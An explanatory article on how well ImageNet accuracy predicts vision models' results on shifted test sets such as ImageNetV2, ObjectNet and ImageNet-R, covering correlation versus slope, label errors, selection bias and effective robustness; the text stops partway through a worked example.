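# Does ImageNet accuracy predict how vision models handle distribution shifts and other kinds of image similarity?

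## ImageNet accuracy and what it means for it to predict another result

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare computer vision models, which are programs that recognise what an image shows. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Most research uses a smaller part called ImageNet-1k, which is usually what people mean by "ImageNet". According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class).

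A model's ImageNet accuracy is the percentage of ImageNet validation images for which it ranks the labelled class first. It has been the usual single score for vision models for more than a decade, and researchers often take a higher score as a sign that a model will also do better on other photographs and tasks. But ImageNet accuracy can predict another result in one sense and not in another.

### From photographs to a percentage

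The images for each ImageNet class came from image search engines, queried with the class name, its synonyms and translations into languages such as Chinese and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then voted on whether each image showed the class. The number of votes required varied, since people agree on "cat" more readily than on "Burmese cat". Such fine distinctions are common in ImageNet, where 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

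Each image carries one label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a model has no way of knowing which of the two to name. The annual ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010, therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label. This is top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy, the stricter measure, looks only at the first guess:

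top-1 accuracy = (number of images whose first guess equals the label) / (number of images)

Each of the 50,000 images counts for 0.002 of a percentage point. Russakovsky and colleagues found that top-1 and top-5 accuracy ranked the competition entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used top-5 alone. Researchers later went back to top-1, which was by far the more common measure by 2022, according to *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025). The two scores can differ widely, which matters when reading older results. For example, a widely used copy of AlexNet, an early neural network, has a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% and a top-1 accuracy of 56.5%.

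AlexNet is also much of the reason the score became standard. In 2012 it won the competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and within a year most entrants had switched to the same type of network. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how techniques now routine in deep learning spread because they raised ImageNet scores. The best reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and by then the field was treating the benchmark as its measure of progress.

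*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) calls top-1 accuracy on ImageNet the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. *ViT-5* (2026), which presents a new network design, treats consistent gains on ImageNet as "strong evidence" that the design can serve as a general-purpose replacement for existing ones. That argument holds only if ImageNet accuracy predicts results beyond ImageNet.

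### Kinds of model, and how each gets a score

Supervised models learn from labeled images. The network's last layer outputs one number per class, and the model's first guess is the class with the highest number. *MAPS* (2026) lists the accuracies of many such models trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50 at 76.13% and the newer ConvNeXt-Base at 84.06%.

Self-supervised models learn from images without labels. The DINO family, for instance, trains a network to match the output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for a different crop of the same picture. A model trained in this way has no list of classes. What it produces is an embedding, a vector of numbers (typically hundreds or thousands of them) that stands for the image. Two images count as similar if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction, which researchers usually measure by cosine similarity:

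cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Vectors at right angles have similarity 0. Embeddings let us test a model on tasks without classes, such as GeneCIS, a benchmark on finding the image most similar to another under a stated condition.

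CLIP consists of an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web, according to *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026). Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an ImageNet image, CLIP computes a text embedding for each of the 1,000 class names and picks the name whose embedding is closest to the image's. This takes no labelled ImageNet examples, so the resulting accuracy is called zero-shot. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 68.38% for one version of CLIP, ViT-L/14.

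A model that only produces embeddings can be scored on ImageNet in two common ways. A linear probe freezes the model's weights and trains a single layer on top, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) fits this layer on 50 training images per class and measures top-1 accuracy on the full validation set. Other probes use all 1.28 million training images. Fine-tuning continues to train the model's own weights on ImageNet, which changes the embedding. A probe's score therefore reflects how easily the classes can be read from the existing embedding, while a fine-tuned score also reflects how well the model adapts to ImageNet.

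One model can have several ImageNet accuracies. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, trained an image–text model called BASIC-L with two different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Changing the optimiser raised the model's zero-shot accuracy by 2.6 points, from 85.7% to 88.3%, but its fine-tuned accuracy by only 0.2 points, from 90.9% to 91.1%. Comparisons between models therefore mean little unless the scores come from the same procedure.

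### Level, order and gain

"ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on X" can mean any of three things. It can be a claim about level, that you can tell from a model's ImageNet accuracy what it will score on X. It can be a claim about order, that the model that is better on ImageNet is also better on X. Or it can be a claim about gain, that each extra point on ImageNet brings a certain number of points on X. An invented example with five models and two tasks shows how some of these claims can be true when others are false.

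| Model | ImageNet | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 65 | 12.5 | 16 |
| 3 | 70 | 13 | 11 |
| 4 | 75 | 13.5 | 17 |
| 5 | 80 | 14 | 13 |

Four statistics describe such a table. Pearson's r measures how closely the models' scores follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Its square, r², is the share of the variation in task scores that the line accounts for. Rank correlation measures how closely the models' order on ImageNet matches their order on the task, ignoring the distances between scores. The slope is how many points the best-fitting line rises on the task for each additional point on ImageNet.

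On task A, r and the rank correlation are both 1, but the slope is only 0.1. ImageNet accuracy perfectly predicts both the order of the models and each model's score, which is 6 plus a tenth of its ImageNet score, even though the two scores are far apart for every model. The best and worst models differ by 20 points on ImageNet but by only 2 points on task A.

Task B has a steeper slope, 0.14, and a much weaker relation. Its r is about 0.36, so the line accounts for some 13% of the variation, and the rank correlation is 0.5. Someone who chose the ImageNet leader would get a score of 13 and miss the model that scores 17. (With only five models, chance alone could easily produce an r of 0.36.) A small slope is therefore not a weak correlation, and a larger slope is not a strong one. The two are linked by a simple identity:

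slope = r × (standard deviation of task scores / standard deviation of ImageNet scores)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. It is very small on task A, so the slope is small however strong the correlation is. Unlike r, the slope also depends on the units of the task's metric.

Freiesleben and Zezulka review the evidence on other image-classification datasets and conclude that ImageNet reliably predicts how models rank on many of them, although the models' scores often drop sharply. They accept using ImageNet accuracy to infer how models will rank on another dataset, but advise caution about using it to infer their scores.

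### Narrow ranges and stretched scales

A correlation also depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose that scores on some task rise by half a point per point of ImageNet accuracy, and that models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the slope is b, the spread of ImageNet scores s, and the scatter e, then

r = b·s / √(b²·s² + e²)

For a group of models whose ImageNet scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, r is 4 / √(16 + 4), or about 0.89. For a group with a standard deviation of 1 point, it is 0.5 / √(0.25 + 4), or about 0.24. Both groups have the same line and the same scatter around it, so r is lower in the second group only because its ImageNet scores vary less. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

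Studies differ widely in the range of ImageNet accuracy they cover. The models in *MAPS* include AlexNet at 56.52% and ConvNeXt-Base at 84.06%, more than 27 points apart. *MoE-ViE* (2026) compares five recent image encoders by linear probe, and their scores range from 86.39% to 88.85%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The top two differ by 0.05 points, or 25 images. A low correlation among encoders this close in accuracy would not show that ImageNet accuracy is irrelevant to the task. Someone choosing between two current models also learns little from a high correlation across a group that includes models as old as AlexNet.

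There is a further complication in that accuracy cannot go above 100%. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half of them, and a straight line through raw percentages treats the two steps as equal. Researchers often convert accuracies to a scale that stretches both ends. The logit of an accuracy p, written as a fraction, is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

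logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), so logit(0.80) = ln(4) ≈ 1.39

The probit is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the area to its left:

probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p), so probit(0.80) ≈ 0.84

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of that curve. On either scale, 50% becomes 0 and the values run to infinity in both directions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found near-straight trends between models' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data. They report that the trends are substantially more precise on these scales than on raw percentages.

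On a logit scale, however, the slope is no longer the number of percentage points by which accuracy on the second test rises for each point on ImageNet. If every model's odds of success on a second test are half its odds on ImageNet, the results form a straight line on logit axes with a slope of exactly 1. A model at 80% on ImageNet has odds of 4, which become 2 on the second test, an accuracy of 66.7%. A model at 90% has odds of 9, which become 4.5, or 81.8%. A 10-point difference on ImageNet therefore corresponds to a difference of about 15 points on the second test.

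### Top scores in 2026 and the limits of the labels

The highest published ImageNet accuracy appears to be the 92.4% in *OmniVec* (2023), from a model that trained on images, video, audio, text and 3D data before fine-tuning. That is more than a point above both the 91.1% that Chen and colleagues reported the same year and the previous best of 91.0%, from 2022. The highest accuracy rose by less than two points between 2022 and 2026. OmniVec2, a later model from the same line, is listed at 89.3% on OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet* leaderboard. Work from 2026 mostly reports scores under tighter rules. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% as a record for linear probes, and *ViT-5* reaches 86.0% with training on ImageNet-1k alone.

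Part of the explanation may be that accuracy has little room left to improve, because many of the labels are wrong. ImageNet's makers, Russakovsky and colleagues, found only 5 errors when they checked 1,500 of the competition's test images. Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the entire validation set and judge about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also find that 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Different standards may explain some of the gap between the two checks. In the later check, annotators rewrote class definitions and left out objects too small to notice at first sight. They were also not experts in fine-grained classes such as animal species, and they could see model predictions as they worked. An earlier relabelling of 625 classes, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*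 (2026), also found problems, with no correct label for about 5% of images.

The new labels give a rough ceiling for accuracy on the original labels. Of the validation images, 48,114 show at least one ImageNet class, and the annotators accepted the original label on 43,964 of these. A model that always named a valid object would therefore agree with the original labels on at most 91.4% of these images, and on fewer if it sometimes named a different valid object from the one in the original label. EVA-02, the strongest model that Volkov and colleagues tested, agrees with the original labels on 91.33%.

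EVA-02 matches the original label on about 43,940 images. Because it also makes mistakes on images whose label the annotators accepted, at most about 42,570 of these matches can be on such images, according to the published counts. EVA-02 therefore gives the label the annotators rejected on at least 1,370 images, a third of all those with a rejected label. If the new labels are right, the model has learned some patterns in the dataset's labelling errors as well as how to recognise objects, and both raise its accuracy. Models can therefore score above 91.4%, but gains near or above that level are hard to interpret.

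*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on the original ImageNet labels with their accuracy on a new set of labels. Among the less accurate half of the models, the relation was strongly linear, with a slope of 0.86. The relation was weaker among the more accurate models, and several models' predictions matched the new labels more often than the original labels did.

Correcting the labels also raises the accuracy of some kinds of model more than others. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, EVA-02 gains 0.05 points from the new labels, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, gains 5.10. Smaller differences in gain can change the ranking. The self-supervised DINOv3 leads SigLIP2, an image–text model similar to CLIP, by 86.49% to 85.82% with the original labels, but SigLIP2 leads by 88.43% to 87.69% with the new ones.

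## New test sets for the same classes: accuracy falls, and the order of models mostly holds

The most direct test of ImageNet accuracy is to run the same models on new photographs of the same classes. New photographs always differ somewhat from the old ones, and a systematic difference between a model's training and test images is called a distribution shift. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is measured on held-out images from the original source, usually ImageNet here, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on images from a different source.

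### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models to do well on the same validation images, so some of the apparent progress might have come from adapting to those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set in the same way as the first. They searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each class and kept only images uploaded in roughly the same period as ImageNet's. They then gave Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 images and asked which ones showed the class. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who picked it is the image's selection frequency.

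The grids also contained original validation images, so the researchers could match the new set to the old one. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish images had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, then four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range. After removing mislabelled images by hand, they had a test set of 10,000 images, ten per class, called ImageNetV2.

All the models scored lower on it, by roughly 11 to 14 points, but their order barely changed. Some of the results:

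| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Rank on ImageNet | Rank on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (a method older than deep networks) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

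The changes at the top involve models that are nearly tied. With 10,000 images, each new accuracy has a 95% margin of error of up to 1 point, so the test cannot separate PNASNet from NASNet-A. Across all models, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

ImageNetV2 accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2

with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.19 for the slope.

That slope is their main evidence against overfitting to the old test set. Later models come from more rounds of tuning on the validation images. If tuning had inflated the scores, later models should have gained little on the new images, and the line should have flattened. Instead, each additional point on ImageNet went with slightly more than a point on ImageNetV2. They concede that their data cannot rule out a drop due to tuning that is about the same number of points for every model.

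However, a slope above 1 does not quite mean that better models are more robust. Most of these models have accuracies closer to 50% on the new set than on the old one, and the same improvement in odds adds more percentage points near 50%. On a probit scale, the line through PNASNet and AlexNet has a slope of about 0.94, which is still far from the plateau that heavy overfitting would produce.

If overfitting does not explain the drop, the choice of images might. From the same pool of candidates, the researchers built two more test sets with different rules for choosing images. One took the ten images per class that workers selected most often, and models scored an average of 2.1 points higher on it than on ImageNet. The other took images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and models scored 3.2 points lower. On ImageNetV2, they scored 11.8 points lower. The labels in all three sets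 had passed the same checks, yet average accuracy differed by up to 14 points, about the same as the range among all the convolutional networks in the study that were better than AlexNet. A straight line fitted the results well on each set. So the order of models holds when the rule for choosing images changes, but their accuracy depends heavily on that rule.

### How much of the drop comes from noisy selection

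ImageNetV2 was meant to match ImageNet in selection frequency. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that it does not, because ten votes per image give only a noisy estimate. The paper illustrates the problem with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Suppose we flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads each time. Their records match those of the rigged coins, but on the next flip they will land heads only half the time.

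Flickr candidates are like the fair coins. ImageNet's makers had already discarded most unclear images, while the candidate pool was still full of them. If a candidate and an ImageNet image both get eight votes out of ten, the candidate is more likely to have been lucky. In a simple model of the process, the true selection frequencies in the new set are a mixture of the two sources:

share that follows ImageNet = n / (n + α + β)

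Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the Flickr pool. With α = β = 2, ten workers give a mix of 71% ImageNet and 29% Flickr pool, and 40 workers give 91% and 9%. The mismatch shrinks as the number of workers grows but never disappears.

Engstrom and colleagues then collected votes from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the original experiment, ImageNetV2 had been slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. Reweighting ImageNetV2 with the new votes reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points. A standard correction for the remaining noise reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller statistical model reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. By the last estimate, the difference in selection frequency accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

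The bias shows up in the original votes as well as in those from the new workers, who might have voted differently because they were better paid and had to have a good record on the platform. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the ten votes per image, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts. They could not fully explain the remaining 3.6 points, which might come from overfitting, a real difference between the photographs, or further bias in the votes.

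The correction changes the estimated size of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 and the estimated gain from better models, but not the order of models. The corrected accuracies still follow a straight line, but its slope is 1.01 ± 0.09 instead of 1.13 ± 0.05, so there is no longer good evidence that models gain more on new images than on old ones. Models are still less accurate on these 10,000 photographs than on the original test images. People don't seem to show the same drop, since later work cited in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found them about equally accurate on the two sets.

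Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, built a counterpart to ImageNet called LAIONet by selecting images from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, using only the captions. Images within a class were much less alike than in ImageNet, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them. Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that people who look at pictures when building a dataset favour typical ones, and that selecting by caption does this much less. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a model will be on less carefully chosen photographs.

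### Test sets that differ on purpose

ImageNetV2 was an attempt to copy ImageNet. Other researchers built test sets with the same class names but deliberately different images.

ObjectNet tests whether models depend on the usual settings and angles of photographs. Its makers had people take new pictures instead of collecting existing ones online (*Spoken ObjectNet*, 2021), and they controlled the background, object rotation and viewpoint (*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, 2021). The objects are ordinary, movable indoor items that are neither fragile nor dangerous. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and has 18,574 images in those classes. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports a drop in accuracy of about 40–45% from ImageNet to ObjectNet.

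Some of that drop may have causes other than angles or settings. ObjectNet pictures often contain several objects, while ImageNet pictures tend to show one. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that a model trained mostly on single objects may fail because it names the wrong thing in a cluttered room, and proposes testing models on the labelled object alone, cut out of the picture. Taori and colleagues note that a reanalysis of ObjectNet also found possible problems with the labels, but that a substantial drop remained after allowing for them.

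ImageNet-R (for "renditions") and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with other kinds of depiction. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings and sculptures. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 black-and-white sketches, about 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. A sketch keeps an object's outline but loses its colour and texture, so a model that recognises leopards mainly by their spots will do poorly on sketches of them.

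ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs chosen because a model fails on them. Its makers downloaded images for 200 classes from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, then deleted every image that ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified correctly. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that they also deleted images for which it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, leaving 7,500. Unlike the other test sets here, which are each defined by a kind of picture, ImageNet-A is partly defined by the mistakes of one network.

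### Straight lines across many models

To see how general the ImageNetV2 pattern was, Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They fitted each trend line on a logit scale, using only the 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet-1k without any special technique for robustness. When a test set covered only some classes, they compared accuracy on it with accuracy on ImageNet images of the same classes.

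The fit for ImageNetV2 had an r² of 1.00 after rounding. For ObjectNet it was 0.95, even though the pictures are very different and accuracy drops much more. Of two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust also reached 0.95 and YTBB-Robust reached 0.83. YTBB-Robust has only 2,530 images and 24 broad categories, which match ImageNet's classes poorly, so its scores are noisier. Some models trained on far more data than ImageNet-1k do better on the new test sets than these fits predict.

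These results support using ImageNet accuracy to predict how models will rank on a new test set. You can also closely estimate a standard model's ObjectNet accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy, but only after running other models on ObjectNet to fit the line that relates the two. You can't predict from a model's ImageNet score alone whether its accuracy on a new test set will fall by 12 points or 40.

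On ImageNet-A, the results form two lines that meet at a sharp bend, which Taori and colleagues call a "knee". Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. For models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet corresponds to at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

The bend comes from the way the set was made, and filtering against a different network would have put it somewhere else. The filter removed every image that ResNet-50 got right, so ResNet-50 would score zero on the rest however good it was. Weaker models that share most of its mistakes also score near the bottom. A stronger model makes different mistakes, so it gets credit for images that ResNet-50 got wrong, but the set has no images that ResNet-50 got right and the stronger model gets wrong. ImageNet-A therefore exaggerates the difference between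 ResNet-50 and its successors, and its steep slope is a poor guide to how much accuracy on hard photographs in general rises with each point of ImageNet accuracy.

A year later, Miller and colleagues examined how far the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets extends beyond ImageNet. They trained or collected more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations. Only 219 of the models were used to compare ImageNet with ImageNetV2, where r² was 0.996 on a probit scale. Many more were trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. When accuracy on CIFAR-10 was compared with accuracy on four other test sets with the same classes, r² was between 0.991 and 0.997. For satellite images from later years than the training data, r² was 0.984. This pattern is called "accuracy on the line", after the title of their paper.

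Miller and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to test whether improving a model moves it along the line, which a correlation between finished models does not show. They varied one thing at a time: model size and other settings, the length of training, and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of the full set. Each change moved models along the same line (r² = 0.99). Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, followed it too. For this pair of datasets, then, an ordinary improvement in ID accuracy brings the OOD gain that the line predicts. They also found shifts with no clear line, including one between hospitals in images of breast tissue.

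### When a straight line has to appear

It is not obvious why models with such different designs should fall on one line. Recht and colleagues offered a simple picture. Suppose that each image has a difficulty, that each model has a skill, and that a model's chance of getting an image right depends only on the difference between the two. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, then

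probit(accuracy) = (skill − m) / √(s² + 1)

A second test set has its own m and s but the same list of skills. Both probit accuracies are then straight-line functions of skill, so each is a straight-line function of the other. The data fit this quite well. The probit line through PNASNet and AlexNet in the table above predicts 25.3% for Fisher vectors on ImageNetV2, and the measured accuracy is 24.1%. A line through the same two models in raw percentages predicts 21.1%.

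Giving each model a single number, as this picture does, already puts the models in a fixed order, which is much of what needed explaining. Miller and colleagues instead model the data. They assume two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, and treat an image as a list x of d numbers. Images of class +1 scatter around a point μ and those of class −1 around −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A classifier has a list of weights θ and outputs +1 if θ · x is positive and −1 otherwise.

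For an image of class +1, θ · x follows a bell curve with mean θ · μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. The classifier is right when the result is positive. By symmetry, the same holds for class −1, so

probit(ID accuracy) = (θ · μ) / (σ‖θ‖)

Now let the distribution shift. The centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, and σ becomes γσ. The factor α stretches or shrinks the useful signal, γ changes the amount of scatter, and Δ is a step of length 1 in a random direction, scaled by β. Putting the new values into the formula gives

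probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ · Δ)/‖θ‖

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. Only the second term can move a classifier off that line. Its last factor, (θ · Δ)/‖θ‖, is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random step. When the dimension d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so this cosine is typically around 1/√d.

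With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

(β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

With β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.004 on the probit scale in 100,000 dimensions, or less than a fifth of a percentage point. In 100 dimensions it is about 0.14, or up to 5 points. If α = 0.7, the shift lowers one classifier's accuracy from 80% ID to about 72%, and another's from 90% to about 81–82%. Both stay on the line and in the same order.

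The proof covers only two classes and linear classifiers, although some nonlinear methods followed the same line in a simulation. It is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter, because the line can stop holding when any of them fails.

One assumption is that the shift doesn't depend on the models. Someone who picks Δ after looking at a classifier can aim it at that classifier's weakness, and then the cosine is no longer small. ImageNet-A is loosely similar, since its images were selected using ResNet-50's mistakes.

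Another is that the models have learned nothing about the shift. If a model's additional training data included something like Δ, its weights may have moved in a helpful direction, which puts the model above the line.

The model also assumes that the scatter has the same shape before and after the shift. In an invented example with two features, the first has a class centre at 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a centre at 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that uses only the first feature and one that uses only the second both have a probit accuracy of 1, or 84.1%. Adding independent noise with standard deviation 1 to both features lowers the first classifier to 1/√2 on the probit scale, or 76.0%. It lowers the second to 0.1/√1.01, or 54.0%, because the noise is much larger than that feature's signal. Their ID accuracy was identical, so it could not have predicted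 this difference. If the noise had been proportional to each feature's scatter, both would have fallen to 76.0%.

Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction on CIFAR-10. When they added equal noise in all directions, r² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images, r² rose to 0.93. The pattern of variation therefore explains at least some of the cases where the linear relationship fails, but the theory cannot yet predict whether a new collection of photographs will produce a straight line.

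### Weaker relations among similar models

Most of the evidence so far comes from supervised models with very different ImageNet accuracies. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, tested twelve self-supervised models whose accuracies are much closer together. New self-supervised methods often beat the previous best on ImageNet by about a point. The researchers suspected that some of these methods came out ahead because ImageNet happened to suit them, an effect called a "benchmark lottery". All twelve models used the same network, ResNet-50, so they differed mainly in how they had learned from unlabelled images. The researchers trained a linear probe on ImageNet for each model.

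On ImageNetV2, the Pearson correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.99 (an r² of 0.98). On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A it was only about 0.6, so a straight line accounts for roughly a third of the variation. Six of the twelve models show what happened:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 | 2.3 |
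| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 2.4 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| BYOL | 73.1 | 59.7 | 20.6 | 21.4 | 1.6 |
| OBoW | 72.8 | 59.8 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 3.3 |
| SimCLR | 67.5 | 52.8 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 1.1 |

Of the twelve models, DINO is the most accurate on ImageNet but ranks seventh on renditions (ImageNet-R) and eighth on sketches (ImageNet-Sketch). MoCo is 0.7 points behind DINO on ImageNet but 5.5 points ahead on ImageNet-R and 6.9 ahead on ImageNet-Sketch. Calculated from the published ranks, the rank correlation with ImageNet is 0.92 for ImageNetV2, 0.60 for ImageNet-R and 0.62 for ImageNet-Sketch.

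This seems to contradict Taori and colleagues, who report that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch broadly follow the trends of their other test sets. Much of the difference could arise because the twelve models' ImageNet scores span a narrow range, with a standard deviation of only about 3.3 points. If the standard deviation were 8 points, with the same fitted line and the same scatter around it, the correlation with ImageNet-R would be about 0.9.

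Renditions and sketches produce more scatter than range restriction alone can explain, since the correlation for the same twelve models is 0.99 on ImageNetV2. The smaller number of classes in ImageNet-R does not explain the scatter either, because ImageNet-Sketch has all 1,000 and gives about the same result. A likely reason is that the training methods lead models to rely on different features, some of which are better preserved in drawings than others. If so, no single skill determines the order of models on both photographs and drawings.

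The ImageNet-A result is harder to interpret. Every model here is a ResNet-50, and ImageNet-A consists of images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. All twelve models score between 1.1% and 3.3%, at the bottom of the knee, so the best and worst differ by only about 165 images. OBoW's first place on this test is enough to make it the best model overall if the five alternative tests are combined with a geometric mean, which gives weight to relative differences in low scores. MoCo ranks first if the average is weighted by the number of images.

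In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared many more models, which were even closer to one another. The models were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Training thousands of these from scratch would take a great deal of computation, so they used three large "supernets", each of which contains many smaller networks that share its weights. They drew 1,000 networks from each supernet, varying in width, depth and other dimensions, and tested all 3,000 on eight datasets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but not ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

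To compare orders, they used Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that come in the same order on two tests minus the share that come in opposite orders. They conclude that the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and OOD accuracy is "not very high". It was strongest on ImageNet-P, which contains only slightly altered ImageNet images. The network with the best ImageNet accuracy at each model size was generally not the best under a shift.

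A low τ is to be expected within the three supernets, because the best network beat the worst by only 1.06, 2.25 and 0.56 points on ImageNet. A single accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.18 points on 50,000 images. Networks that share weights tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences between them are estimated more precisely than this, but many of the 1,000 networks in a group must still be practically tied on ImageNet.

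OOD accuracy varied more, by 3.8, 4.9 and 2.7 points on average in the three groups, and by as much as 11.85 points on one shift. So networks with almost the same ImageNet accuracy can differ noticeably under a shift. Ho and colleagues found that the embedding dimension, which is how many numbers represent each patch, can help predict which will do better, since networks with a larger one were generally more accurate under a shift. Depth had only a slight relation to OOD accuracy (τ = 0.19), and the number of attention heads, the parts that compare patches with each other, had almost none (0.07).

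## Effective robustness: accuracy beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts

Suppose model A scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a shifted test set, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with only 5 for A. Taori and colleagues, who give this example, call A the more robust model.

Taori and colleagues start from the straight lines that relate ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on new test sets. Standard models that do better on ImageNet also do better on the shifted images, so part of any model's shifted accuracy comes from being good at recognising objects. To separate robustness from this general accuracy, they compare each model with the trend. Model B leads by 10 points on ImageNet but by only 1 point on the shifted images.

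### Distance from the line

Let β(x) be the accuracy on the shifted test set that the trend of standard models predicts for a model with accuracy x on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model f is its actual accuracy minus that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test set. On a plot of acc₂ against acc₁, ρ is the model's height above the fitted line. Taori and colleagues fit the line on a logit scale and convert its predictions back to percentages, so ρ is in percentage points.

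As an invented example, take the baseline logit(y) = 0.9 × logit(x) − 0.5 and a model with 76% on ImageNet:

logit(0.76) = ln(0.76 / 0.24) ≈ 1.153

0.9 × 1.153 − 0.5 ≈ 0.537

β(0.76) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.537)) ≈ 0.631

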